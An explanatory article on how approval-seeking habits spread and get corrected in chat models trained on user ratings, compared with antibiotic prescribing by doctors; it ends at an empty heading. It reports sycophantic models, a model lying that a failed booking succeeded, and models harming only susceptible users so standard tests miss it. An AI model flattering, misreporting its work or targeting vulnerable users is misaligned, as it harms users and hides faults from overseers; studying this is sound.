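# How fast approval-seeking habits spread and are corrected in AI models and in professions

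## What spreads, among whom, and how speed is measured

An approval-seeking habit is a settled tendency to do what earns a good rating or a pleased reaction, even when it serves the person worse. Professionals can have this habit, and so can language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. A company can train the habit into a model within days and then release that model to every user, while in a profession such as medicine the habit spreads person by person, often over years or decades. Comparing the two speeds requires defining what counts as having the habit and which period is being measured.

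### The habit in a chatbot and in a doctor

Pleasing people is not a fault in itself. Good answers usually earn good ratings, and careful doctors usually have grateful patients. Approval-seeking is visible only when what people approve of differs from what benefits them.

One example of approval-seeking in a chatbot is praising a bad plan instead of warning the user about it. In April 2025, ChatGPT praised a user's business idea for literal "shit on a stick", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asks its models to be a "firm sounding board" when people want their ideas criticized, according to its Model Spec, the public document on how the models should behave.

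Researchers call approval-seeking in language models sycophancy, which means flattering, agreeing with or validating the user beyond what is true or sound. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, only for affirming a user's stance against the facts or sound judgment, and notes that other work extends it to approval-seeking that involves no factual error.

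A model can also praise a user excessively while disagreeing with them. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured praise separately from agreement. They scored how much praise a reply contained, estimated how much the user's contribution warranted given that user's likely ability, and counted the excess. Getting a sum right, for example, warrants some praise for a five-year-old but none for an engineer. By this measure, 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise, as did 12.0% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and in 0.3% of those about chemistry. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, though. When two teachers with decades of classroom experience labeled the same replies,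 their agreement was only 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any estimate of how common the habit is, and so of how fast it grows, therefore depends on what the researcher counts as excessive.

The standard example of approval-seeking in doctors is prescribing an antibiotic for a cold. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explains in *Manage Common Cold* that antibiotics will not make the patient feel better. They can also do harm, from a rash to a severe bowel infection. But many patients want one, and are content when the doctor prescribes it.

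The reward for doing so is small but measurable. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 rated video visits for colds and bronchitis at one American company. Patients gave five stars after 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic and 92.4% of those that ended with no prescription. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and visits, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic. The researchers doubt that the gap means much when nearly everyone gives five stars, and prescribing something else, such as a nasal spray, closed more than half of it. The relative difference was larger for one-star ratings, which followed 2.4% of visits without a prescription and 0.1% of those with an antibiotic, so a doctor who fears a very bad review for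 not prescribing has more grounds than the averages suggest.

Approval can take forms other than star ratings. In interviews for *Clinical Uncertainty Influences Antibiotic Prescribing for Upper Respiratory Tract Infections*, a hospital physician in rural Shandong, China, described losing a patient to a colleague who did prescribe antibiotics. Another said that disappointed patients had complained and that the director had then asked questions.

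### From raw text to a released chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

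Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference learning then trains it on judgments of which answers people like better. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses those judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will rate an answer. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

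Companies mix several signals at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that one source for that last signal is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Post-training can greatly change a model's manner with a modest amount of computing. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, took another 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the pre-training figure. These numbers are several years old and leave out the cost of collecting human judgments.

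Developers can save a model's weights at any point in training. They can deploy the saved version, called a checkpoint, copy it exactly, or restore it months later. Putting an earlier checkpoint back into service is called a rollback, and no profession has anything like it.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the candidate model and has its staff try it. It then runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their behavior. If the company is satisfied, it switches its servers to the new checkpoint, and everyone on that service then uses the same weights.

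On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6 Luna that it had brought to ChatGPT on October 7 with one meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the change covered everyone on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, as well as people who use ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept a different main model and got the new version only after using up their message allowance. "All users" therefore means all users of a given model, which is still a great many people, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total weekly users at 1.2 billion. The new checkpoint made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A checkpoint determines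 all of the model's behavior, so replacing it to remove one habit can change others.

### A profession as a population

Each member of a profession either has the habit or does not. The habit spreads or recedes as members take it up or drop it. It can also become more or less common without any individual changing, because newcomers with different habits replace those who retire. Sociologists call this cohort replacement.

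In medicine the habit forms part of a doctor's practice style, the way a practitioner usually treats cases that leave room for choice. Turner, van Driel and colleagues (2025), in *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections*, followed 3,175 trainee family doctors in 1,278 Australian practices. The trainees prescribed antibiotics for 36.2% of new respiratory infections, but the rate in individual practices ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of those extremes come from practices that contributed only a handful of cases. The middle half of practices lay between 24% and 46%, which is still a wide range for the same set of complaints. Differences between practices accounted for about 8% of the variation in prescribing, but only about 3% once the researchers allowed for differences between individual trainees, so much of the apparent difference between practices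 came from the trainees working in them.

Doctors also report responding differently to the same pressure. In *Between Patient Pressure and Professional Responsibility*, a survey of 180 physicians, 80.6% said that their patients typically expect an antibiotic, and 63.9% said that patients show dissatisfaction when they do not get one. Yet 87.2% said that they do not give in. The true share is probably lower, since few doctors would want to admit to giving in.

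A prescribing rate is only a rough gauge of the habit, because doctors also prescribe for reasons other than approval, including honest doubt about whether an infection will turn serious. Dividing doctors into those who have the habit and those who don't is also a simplification, since one doctor may give way to one patient in ten and another to nine in ten. If a country's rate falls by a third, every doctor may be prescribing slightly less, or a third of them may have stopped altogether. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a chat model, since the 15.1% for GPT-5.4 is how often a single model overpraised.

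### Three spans of time

Three measurements describe how a habit comes and goes. Spread time runs from the habit's first appearance to its near-full presence in a population or user base. Detection lag runs from the habit's presence to its recognition as a fault by those who can act. Correction time runs from that recognition to the habit's removal. The ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, fits on a short timeline, with dates from OpenAI:

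| Date in 2025 | Event | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins sending the update to users | Spread time and detection lag begin |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches the last users | Spread time ends, after about one day |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model behaves badly | Detection lag ends, after about three days; correction time begins |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback is complete | Correction time ends, after about two days |

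Detection lag starts as soon as the habit is present, even if it has not yet reached everyone, so it can overlap with spread time. Detection lag and correction time add up to the period during which people encountered the habit, which was about five days in this case.

In a profession, all of these dates are hard to pin down. Nobody records which doctor first prescribed for a cold to please a patient, and the habit may never become nearly universal. Researchers therefore have to choose workable markers, such as the years in which a prescribing rate rose from 10% to 90% of its eventual peak.

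Recognition is even harder to date. A few people at one company can decide that a model is at fault and withdraw it. In medicine, the people who can act include guideline writers, employers and ultimately every doctor who prescribes, and these groups may recognise a problem at different times. Australian guidelines advise against antibiotics for acute bronchitis, but the trainees whom Turner and colleagues followed prescribed them in 74.1% of new cases. If recognition is dated from the guidelines, the problem had been detected long before, but correction was still far from complete.

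### Forming a habit and reaching people with it

"Fast" can refer to how quickly a disposition forms, or to how quickly it reaches people once it has formed.

Forming a model takes as long as training it. Commercial developers rarely publish training times, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports them for an open model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. On a cluster of 1,024 specialized chips, pre-training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Supervised fine-tuning took two of the nine, including evaluation. A full set of DPO runs took about 18 hours, although an unstable cluster spread them over several days, and reinforcement learning took about five days. The team later continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days to improve the model. None of this training was aimed at flattery, and the times don't show how soon sycophancy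 would appear during it. They do show that the kind of training that gives a model its manner takes hours, days or a few weeks.

How quickly a habit reaches users hardly depends on how long the model took to train. Once a checkpoint exists, a company needs about a day to release it to all its users, as in April 2025.

In a profession, an approval-seeking habit has to form separately in each practitioner and affects only that practitioner's patients, so its reach depends on how many practitioners form it. Kambam and colleagues studied a telemedicine company where 298 doctors and nurse practitioners handled 68,607 visits for colds and bronchitis in a year, with a median of 172 visits each. A clinician with the median number of visits who took up the habit would have brought it to only 172 of them. All 298 clinicians would have had to form the habit for it to reach all the company's patients.

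There is some reason to expect that a habit which spreads faster can also be corrected faster, because the servers that deliver a new checkpoint to every user in a day can restore an old one just as quickly. No profession can do that with its members. But correction time starts only when someone recognizes the fault, and a quick release does not by itself make anyone notice it sooner, so server speed alone does not determine whether faster spread allows faster correction.

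## How user ratings change a model from one training round to the next

When a company retrains a chat model on its users' ratings, habits that earned good ratings become more common. Users then rate the new model, and the company can train on those ratings too. How quickly a habit grows depends on how much better it scores than the alternative, and on whether each round of training keeps the model close to the original or to the version from the round before.

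### From a reaction to new weights

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the feedback loop Meta ran on its Meta AI chatbot. The loop begins when a user presses and holds on one of the chatbot's messages and chooses a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. Developers can also use signals that people don't intend as ratings, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

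The Meta team then collected a million examples and labeled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts are so rare, the team oversampled answers that had received them until they made up 10% of the examples. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example even if the user was content with it but hadn't pressed anything.

A reward model learned from these labels to estimate how likely an answer was to get a heart, given up to ten turns of preceding conversation. It scored an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals too low because users seldom gave refusals a heart.

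Finally, the team trained the chat model itself, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. For each prompt, training favored whichever of four candidate answers scored highest, and a penalty limited how far the model could drift from its starting version. Hearts were one of three objectives. The other two were helpfulness and safety, scored by separate reward models trained on the judgments of paid annotators. One iteration took one to two days on 256 high-end chips.

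### What Meta got for its hearts

The team trained three versions of the model that differed only in the weight of the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The team then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
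| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts stayed rare even in the third version, where they rose from 0.100% of messages to 0.128%. This is a 28% gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The 9.7% gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

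The team reports that as hearts rose, helpfulness fell by about 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. Such scores have no natural zero, so these percentages show the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

People often give a heart to the message that ends a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so training favored farewells. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

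Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with false claims, so their results are not direct evidence of sycophancy in the narrow sense. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the model became better at earning a pleased reaction and, by the annotators' standard, less helpful. A training run of a day or two was enough to produce this approval-seeking habit.

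Hearts also had commercial value, since users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The team therefore proposes using the score, alongside checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, to decide which models to release. A company that did so would be selecting for hearts both in training and at release.

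### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Training of this kind usually pursues a standard objective. For each prompt, the developer wants the model whose answers maximize

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Training should keep the new model close to the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two differ. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, then average over answers that the new model writes. The KL divergence is zero when the models are identical. β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

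This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps some of its old probability but gains or loses according to its reward. With a small β, differences in reward matter a great deal, and with a large β the model barely moves. (Shapira and colleagues give the same solution but use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that in their notation a large β means strong optimization.)

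Now suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, one flattering and one candid. Writing out the solution for each and dividing the first by the second makes Z cancel:

new odds of flattery = reference odds × exp(gap / β)

The log-odds of flattery rise by gap/β, where the gap is the flattering answer's reward minus the candid answer's reward.

The effect of a second round depends on the reference model. If the developer replaces the reference with the newly trained model after each round, the log-odds rise by gap/β each time, for a total of n × gap/β after n rounds. If the reference remains the original model, every round has the same solution, so rounds after the first add nothing.

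A model that initially flatters 5% of the time has 1 to 19 odds of flattery. If its gap/β is 0.5, each round with a reset multiplies those odds by about 1.65.

| Rounds of training | Share of flattering answers, reference reset each round | Share of flattering answers, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 51.4% | 8.0% |
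| 8 | 74.2% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 8.0% |
| 12 | 95.5% | 8.0% |

Users show the same mild preference from the first round to the twelfth, and resetting the reference is enough to turn that preference into a near-universal habit in the model. The habit takes about nine rounds to rise from 10% to 90%. At one to two days per round, as at Meta, that would be nine to eighteen days of computing, plus the time to collect new ratings and any delay from the release schedule.

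The same arithmetic applies if the company corrects its ratings after twelve rounds so that flattery no longer earns extra reward. With a fixed reference, the share of flattering answers returns to 5% in the next round, because the solution depends only on the original model and the new reward. With resets, the share stays at 95.5%, because the reference is now the twelfth model and a reward gap of zero leaves its odds unchanged. To get back to 5%, the company would have to reward candor for twelve more rounds, as much as it had rewarded flattery, or go back to an old checkpoint.

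In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if every round reaches its optimum, n resets give the same result as one round with the original reference and the penalty coefficient β divided by n. In the paper's experiments, resets worked better than gradually lowering β, so developers have a reason to use them that is unrelated to flattery.

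Some developers do reset the reference, the version of the model that training penalizes drift from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing it with a recent snapshot of the model so that training can continue for longer, and notes that other developers have argued for dropping the penalty altogether. The paper is about reasoning, not pleasing users, but a company also resets the reference when it starts each update from its current model and penalizes drift only from there.

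### What the formula leaves out

Real training rarely reaches the formula's optimum. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a β of 0.0001. At that setting, even a reward gap of 0.01 would raise the log-odds by 100, and the model would flatter practically every time after a single round. In practice, developers stop much sooner, in this case after 6,000 training steps. The 0.5 in the example is therefore best read as how far a round actually moves the model. A fixed reference also protects less well than the table suggests, because a model that has not reached its optimum can keep moving toward it in later rounds.

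The reward gap won't stay constant either, since developers retrain the reward model on fresh ratings. Wolf and colleagues studied this over four rounds with a small chat model and, in place of human raters, a much larger reward model. When they trained each new reward model on all the ratings collected so far, its scores came closer to the larger model's, and the chat model exploited its errors less. The gains flattened after about three rounds. Retraining this way helps when the problem is the reward model's mistakes, as with the goodbyes at Meta, but not when the raters themselves like flattery, because a more accurate reward model will reproduce that preference more accurately.

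The experiment also compared starting points for each round, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest model, the drift accumulated. The model began exploiting its reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Even with a newly trained reward model, its average score from the stand-in stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This fits the asymmetry in the arithmetic, but part of the cause was that the model's answers had lost their variety, which left later training few different answers to learn from.

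*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which users pick their favorite among several outputs and the developer trains the next model on the picks. The loop has no reward model and no penalty, but the odds of a less-liked output relative to a more-liked one still shrink by at least a certain factor every round, and these reductions compound. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) had already proved that such a loop converges on whatever scores highest if preferences are fixed. The 2026 paper also lets users' preferences drift toward what the model produces. An output with a large enough head start then takes over completely, and users end up preferring it. If that happened with flattery, later ratings would no longer contain much evidence that it was a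 fault.

According to the same theory, a developer can remedy this by mixing enough fixed reference data into every round, which makes the system settle at a single equilibrium wherever it starts. In the example above, suppose that half of each round's training data came from a fixed collection in which 5% of answers flatter, while user choices still multiplied the odds by 1.65 in the other half. The share of flattery would then level off at about 11% instead of climbing toward 100%. Wei and colleagues tested their results on image generators and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so it is an open question how well this applies to a modern chatbot.

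The formula also can't create a new habit, because it multiplies existing probabilities and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. This is not much of a limit in practice, since Huang and Cai (2026) found in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that most of the 30 model lineages they followed already yielded to users before post-training.

### When ratings favor agreement

The worked example assumes that flattery scores higher. Shapira and colleagues examine when this is true for a narrow kind of sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's false belief.

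Their main theorem states that, for the ideal solution above, the change in how often answers show a given behavior equals the covariance, under the reference model, between that behavior and exp(reward/β), divided by Z. Training therefore makes a behavior more common if it is over-represented among answers that score well. Since an answer either agrees with a false belief or doesn't, agreement rises exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones.

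With a strong penalty, the result depends mainly on which group has the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few exceptional answers can determine it. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 10, agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.1. At a β of 10, the average of exp(reward/β) is about 1.11 for agreement and 1.02 for correction, so training makes the model more agreeable. At a β of 1, the averages are about 2.7 and 221, so the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the rest and training makes the model less agreeable. More optimization therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy. The size of the effect also depends on how undecided the model was before training. If it almost always corrects a certain mistake, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

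The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes only from comparisons in which raters choose between the two. It depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often, so agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons and still have the lower average reward if they lose a few overwhelmingly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. If they are right, thumbs and hearts, which nearly all come from the person who wrote the prompt, are a riskier source of training data than the judgments of independent annotators.

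The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The two instructions may also have produced different writing styles, which could have affected the scores.

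The theory correctly predicted the direction of change. The researchers had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it came from.

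Since agreement lost on most of the prompts, ratings do not always push a model toward sycophancy. Data from human raters support this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three collections of human judgments by how far they validated the user. Raters preferred the more validating answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference was also reasonable, because the user was often right.

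When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in favor of validation in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters mostly judge answers to their own questions, so this contrast is consistent with the conjecture that raters favor validation more when they wrote the prompt. But the two collections also differ in their questions, raters and instructions to raters.

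Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the ratings unchanged. During training, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The right amount is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers divided by the same average for corrections, or zero if agreement has no advantage. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, this amount equals the difference between the two rewards. The researchers prove that, among models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model, the resulting model is the closest to the one that ordinary training would have produced.

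The correction only stops agreement from increasing, so any sycophancy in the reference model will remain. It also requires reliable detection of agreement during training, which is hard because agreement can be implicit and a model trained to score well may learn forms that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) had earlier tested a similar penalty, based on a signal read from inside the reward model, and found that it led to less sycophancy than the unmodified reward. In those experiments, the unmodified reward, from a public model called Starling-RM, raised sycophancy only slightly or not at all.

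### Measurements over successive rounds

Few researchers have followed an approval-seeking habit through repeated training on user ratings. The closest experiment is in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They began with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 that behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

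Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In political conversations, it came to agree strongly with the user's beliefs, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it reported that the booking had gone through, because admitting the error earned a thumbs down. The simulated users were easier to please than most people, and in the first experiments all of them rewarded bad behavior, so a model in a real product probably wouldn't change at the same speed.

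The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in the conversation and behaved harmfully only with them. In the worked example the flattering share rises for everybody, but here it would rise to nearly 100% for one user in fifty and stay near zero for the rest, so the average over all users would barely change. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no change even in the most harmful models. A company that relied on those tests could run several more rounds before noticing the habit.

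Adding ordinary safety data to each round did little to prevent the habit, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, though it did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking but led it to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

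The timing of the rating also matters. *RLHS* (2025) compared immediate ratings with ratings given after a simulated user had seen the outcome, such as whether a recommended product really had the feature they wanted. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the benefit to the user fell, in one case below zero. The benefit rose when the model was trained on the later ratings instead.

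When an AI judge supplies the reward, the measured effect has been smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on scoring rules that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with models trained on rules that played down those values. After 1,000 steps, the model trained to emphasize them showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to favor sycophancy, and values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

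Training can also remove the habit quickly, but a low score doesn't prove that it has. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) replaced approval with a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. In one run on Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, the rate at which the model changed its answer when the user stated an opinion stayed between 0.28 and 0.40 for the first seven checkpoints, then dropped to 0.08 at the eighth, where accuracy also peaked. The rate reached zero a few checkpoints later, but by then the model was giving the same answer to every question, so the user's opinion could no longer change it.

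## How often deployed models are updated and what A/B tests select

In the worked example, flattery rose from 10% to 90% of answers in about nine rounds of training. How long that takes depends on how often the developer releases a new version and collects reactions to it. Published intervals range from under two hours to about ten weeks. Many developers also run an A/B test before a full release, which selects again among the trained versions.

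### Update intervals

The shortest intervals between updates come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion. In the post's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

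Cursor also has an agent called Composer, which writes and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update cycle of about five hours, including testing each new checkpoint for regressions before release. Nine such cycles would take about two days, although each one probably changes the model much less than a round in the worked example.

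The Chinese shopping platform Taobao makes daily updates to the model that suggests searches on its homepage. The model's reward comes from users' clicks. In a ten-day A/B test described in *AIGQ* (2026), daily updates raised the click-through rate.

Chatbots change less often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Their release dates are 12 to 41 days apart, 27 on average.

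In 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's main chat model at least ten times by late November, at intervals of roughly two to ten weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on January 22, February 10, March 3, March 16 and May 28. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a new default model arrived on May 5, and OpenAI announced another change of models in August. GPT-6 followed on October 7, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and the less flattering version for free users on October 29. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that paying users got GPT-6.2 on November 23.

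Some of these changes introduced a new model, while others only adjusted an existing model's style. The March 16 update, 13 days after the previous one, reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The January change affected only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which a company can rewrite without any training.

Fresh data works better, which gives developers a practical reason to keep these intervals short. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model separately on conversations from its latest predecessor and on conversations from older versions. In an A/B test, use per active user was 10.6% higher for the model trained on the recent conversations. The team's reward models also became outdated quickly. One correctly predicted annotators' preferences in later batches of live chats only 50% to 55% of the time, little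 better than chance.

### The A/B test as a second round of selection

Training rewards particular answers, while an A/B test compares whole models by users' ratings, return visits or time spent. The company then releases the winner with all its habits. If the more flattering of two models brings more people back, a test that measures return visits will select it, even if training never rewarded flattery.

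At Meta, each version in a test usually received 10% of traffic, and the team read the results after one week. It measured breadth, the average share of days in that week on which a person used the product, and depth, the average amount of use among people who used it at all.

Depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 50 people send two messages each and another 50 send 20 each, for an average of 11. If half of the light users leave, the average rises to 14, although the total number of messages falls. Breadth would fall too, so a developer needs to look at both.

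Companies can select system prompts in the same way. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cycles of this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each cycle, AI agents analyzed recent conversations and wrote up to three new prompts, clinical experts reviewed them, and the company tested them on users for about 48 hours. It first excluded any prompt that did worse than before on automated checks for safety and sycophancy. From the rest, it adopted the one that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, or kept the old prompt if none did better.

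Seven of the eight cycles produced a new winner. The measured gains compound to 29.4%, but this is too high because of the winner's curse, in which a candidate wins partly through luck that also inflates its measured gain. The researchers' corrected total is 13.2%, or a little under 2% per winning prompt. Only two of the eight results were convincing on their own. Repeated selection can therefore add up differences too small to establish in any single test, and it would do the same with a small advantage from flattery. The sycophancy check is a safeguard, but Williams and colleagues found that standard tests often missed sycophancy in models that showed it only to susceptible users.

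OpenAI also adjusts settings according to what users prefer. On January 10, 2026, it shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering, because users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened reasoning time in the Extended setting, which is meant for people who want more thorough reasoning. Twenty-five days later, on February 4, OpenAI restored that setting.

The winning model doesn't always replace its predecessor immediately. For example, paying users could still choose GPT-6 after GPT-6.2 arrived. But OpenAI retires old models within months. When it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on those models' successors. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's notices, lists December 23 as the planned date for removing GPT-5.6 Sol from chat, less than six months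 after it first appeared there.

### Why a week is too short for some harms

A one-week test can detect only what happens within a week. Suppose a habit drives people away, so that use falls steadily by 5% over six months. By the end of the first week, the loss would be about 0.2%. In Meta's tests after the public launch, the margin of error on breadth ranged from about 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, so a loss of that size would be too small to detect. Testing on more people would narrow the margin, but a one-week test would still miss a harm that begins in the third month.

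Many harms would not reduce use. Someone who comes to rely on a chatbot for reassurance may open it more often, and someone who quits a job because the chatbot praised their weak business plan may keep asking it for advice. Both would count as successes in an A/B test that measures return visits.

Some faults do show up quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The company caught the problem quickly because it was already counting flags, and they rose at once. Nobody has a comparable daily count of bad decisions made on a chatbot's advice.

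Longer tests would help but would slow development. Testing every version for six months would allow two releases a year, whereas Meta averaged one every four weeks. A company could instead release the winner and leave a small group on the old version for comparison. Slingshot AI did not do this, because it has a policy against keeping users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. Without such a group, a harm that develops slowly is hard to trace to any one change, especially when the model or its instructions change every few weeks.

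Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that lasting effects on mental health develop too slowly to test for each change. They defend next-day return as a substitute partly because people who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. But this is a correlation, and people who are already improving may be more likely to keep using an app.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

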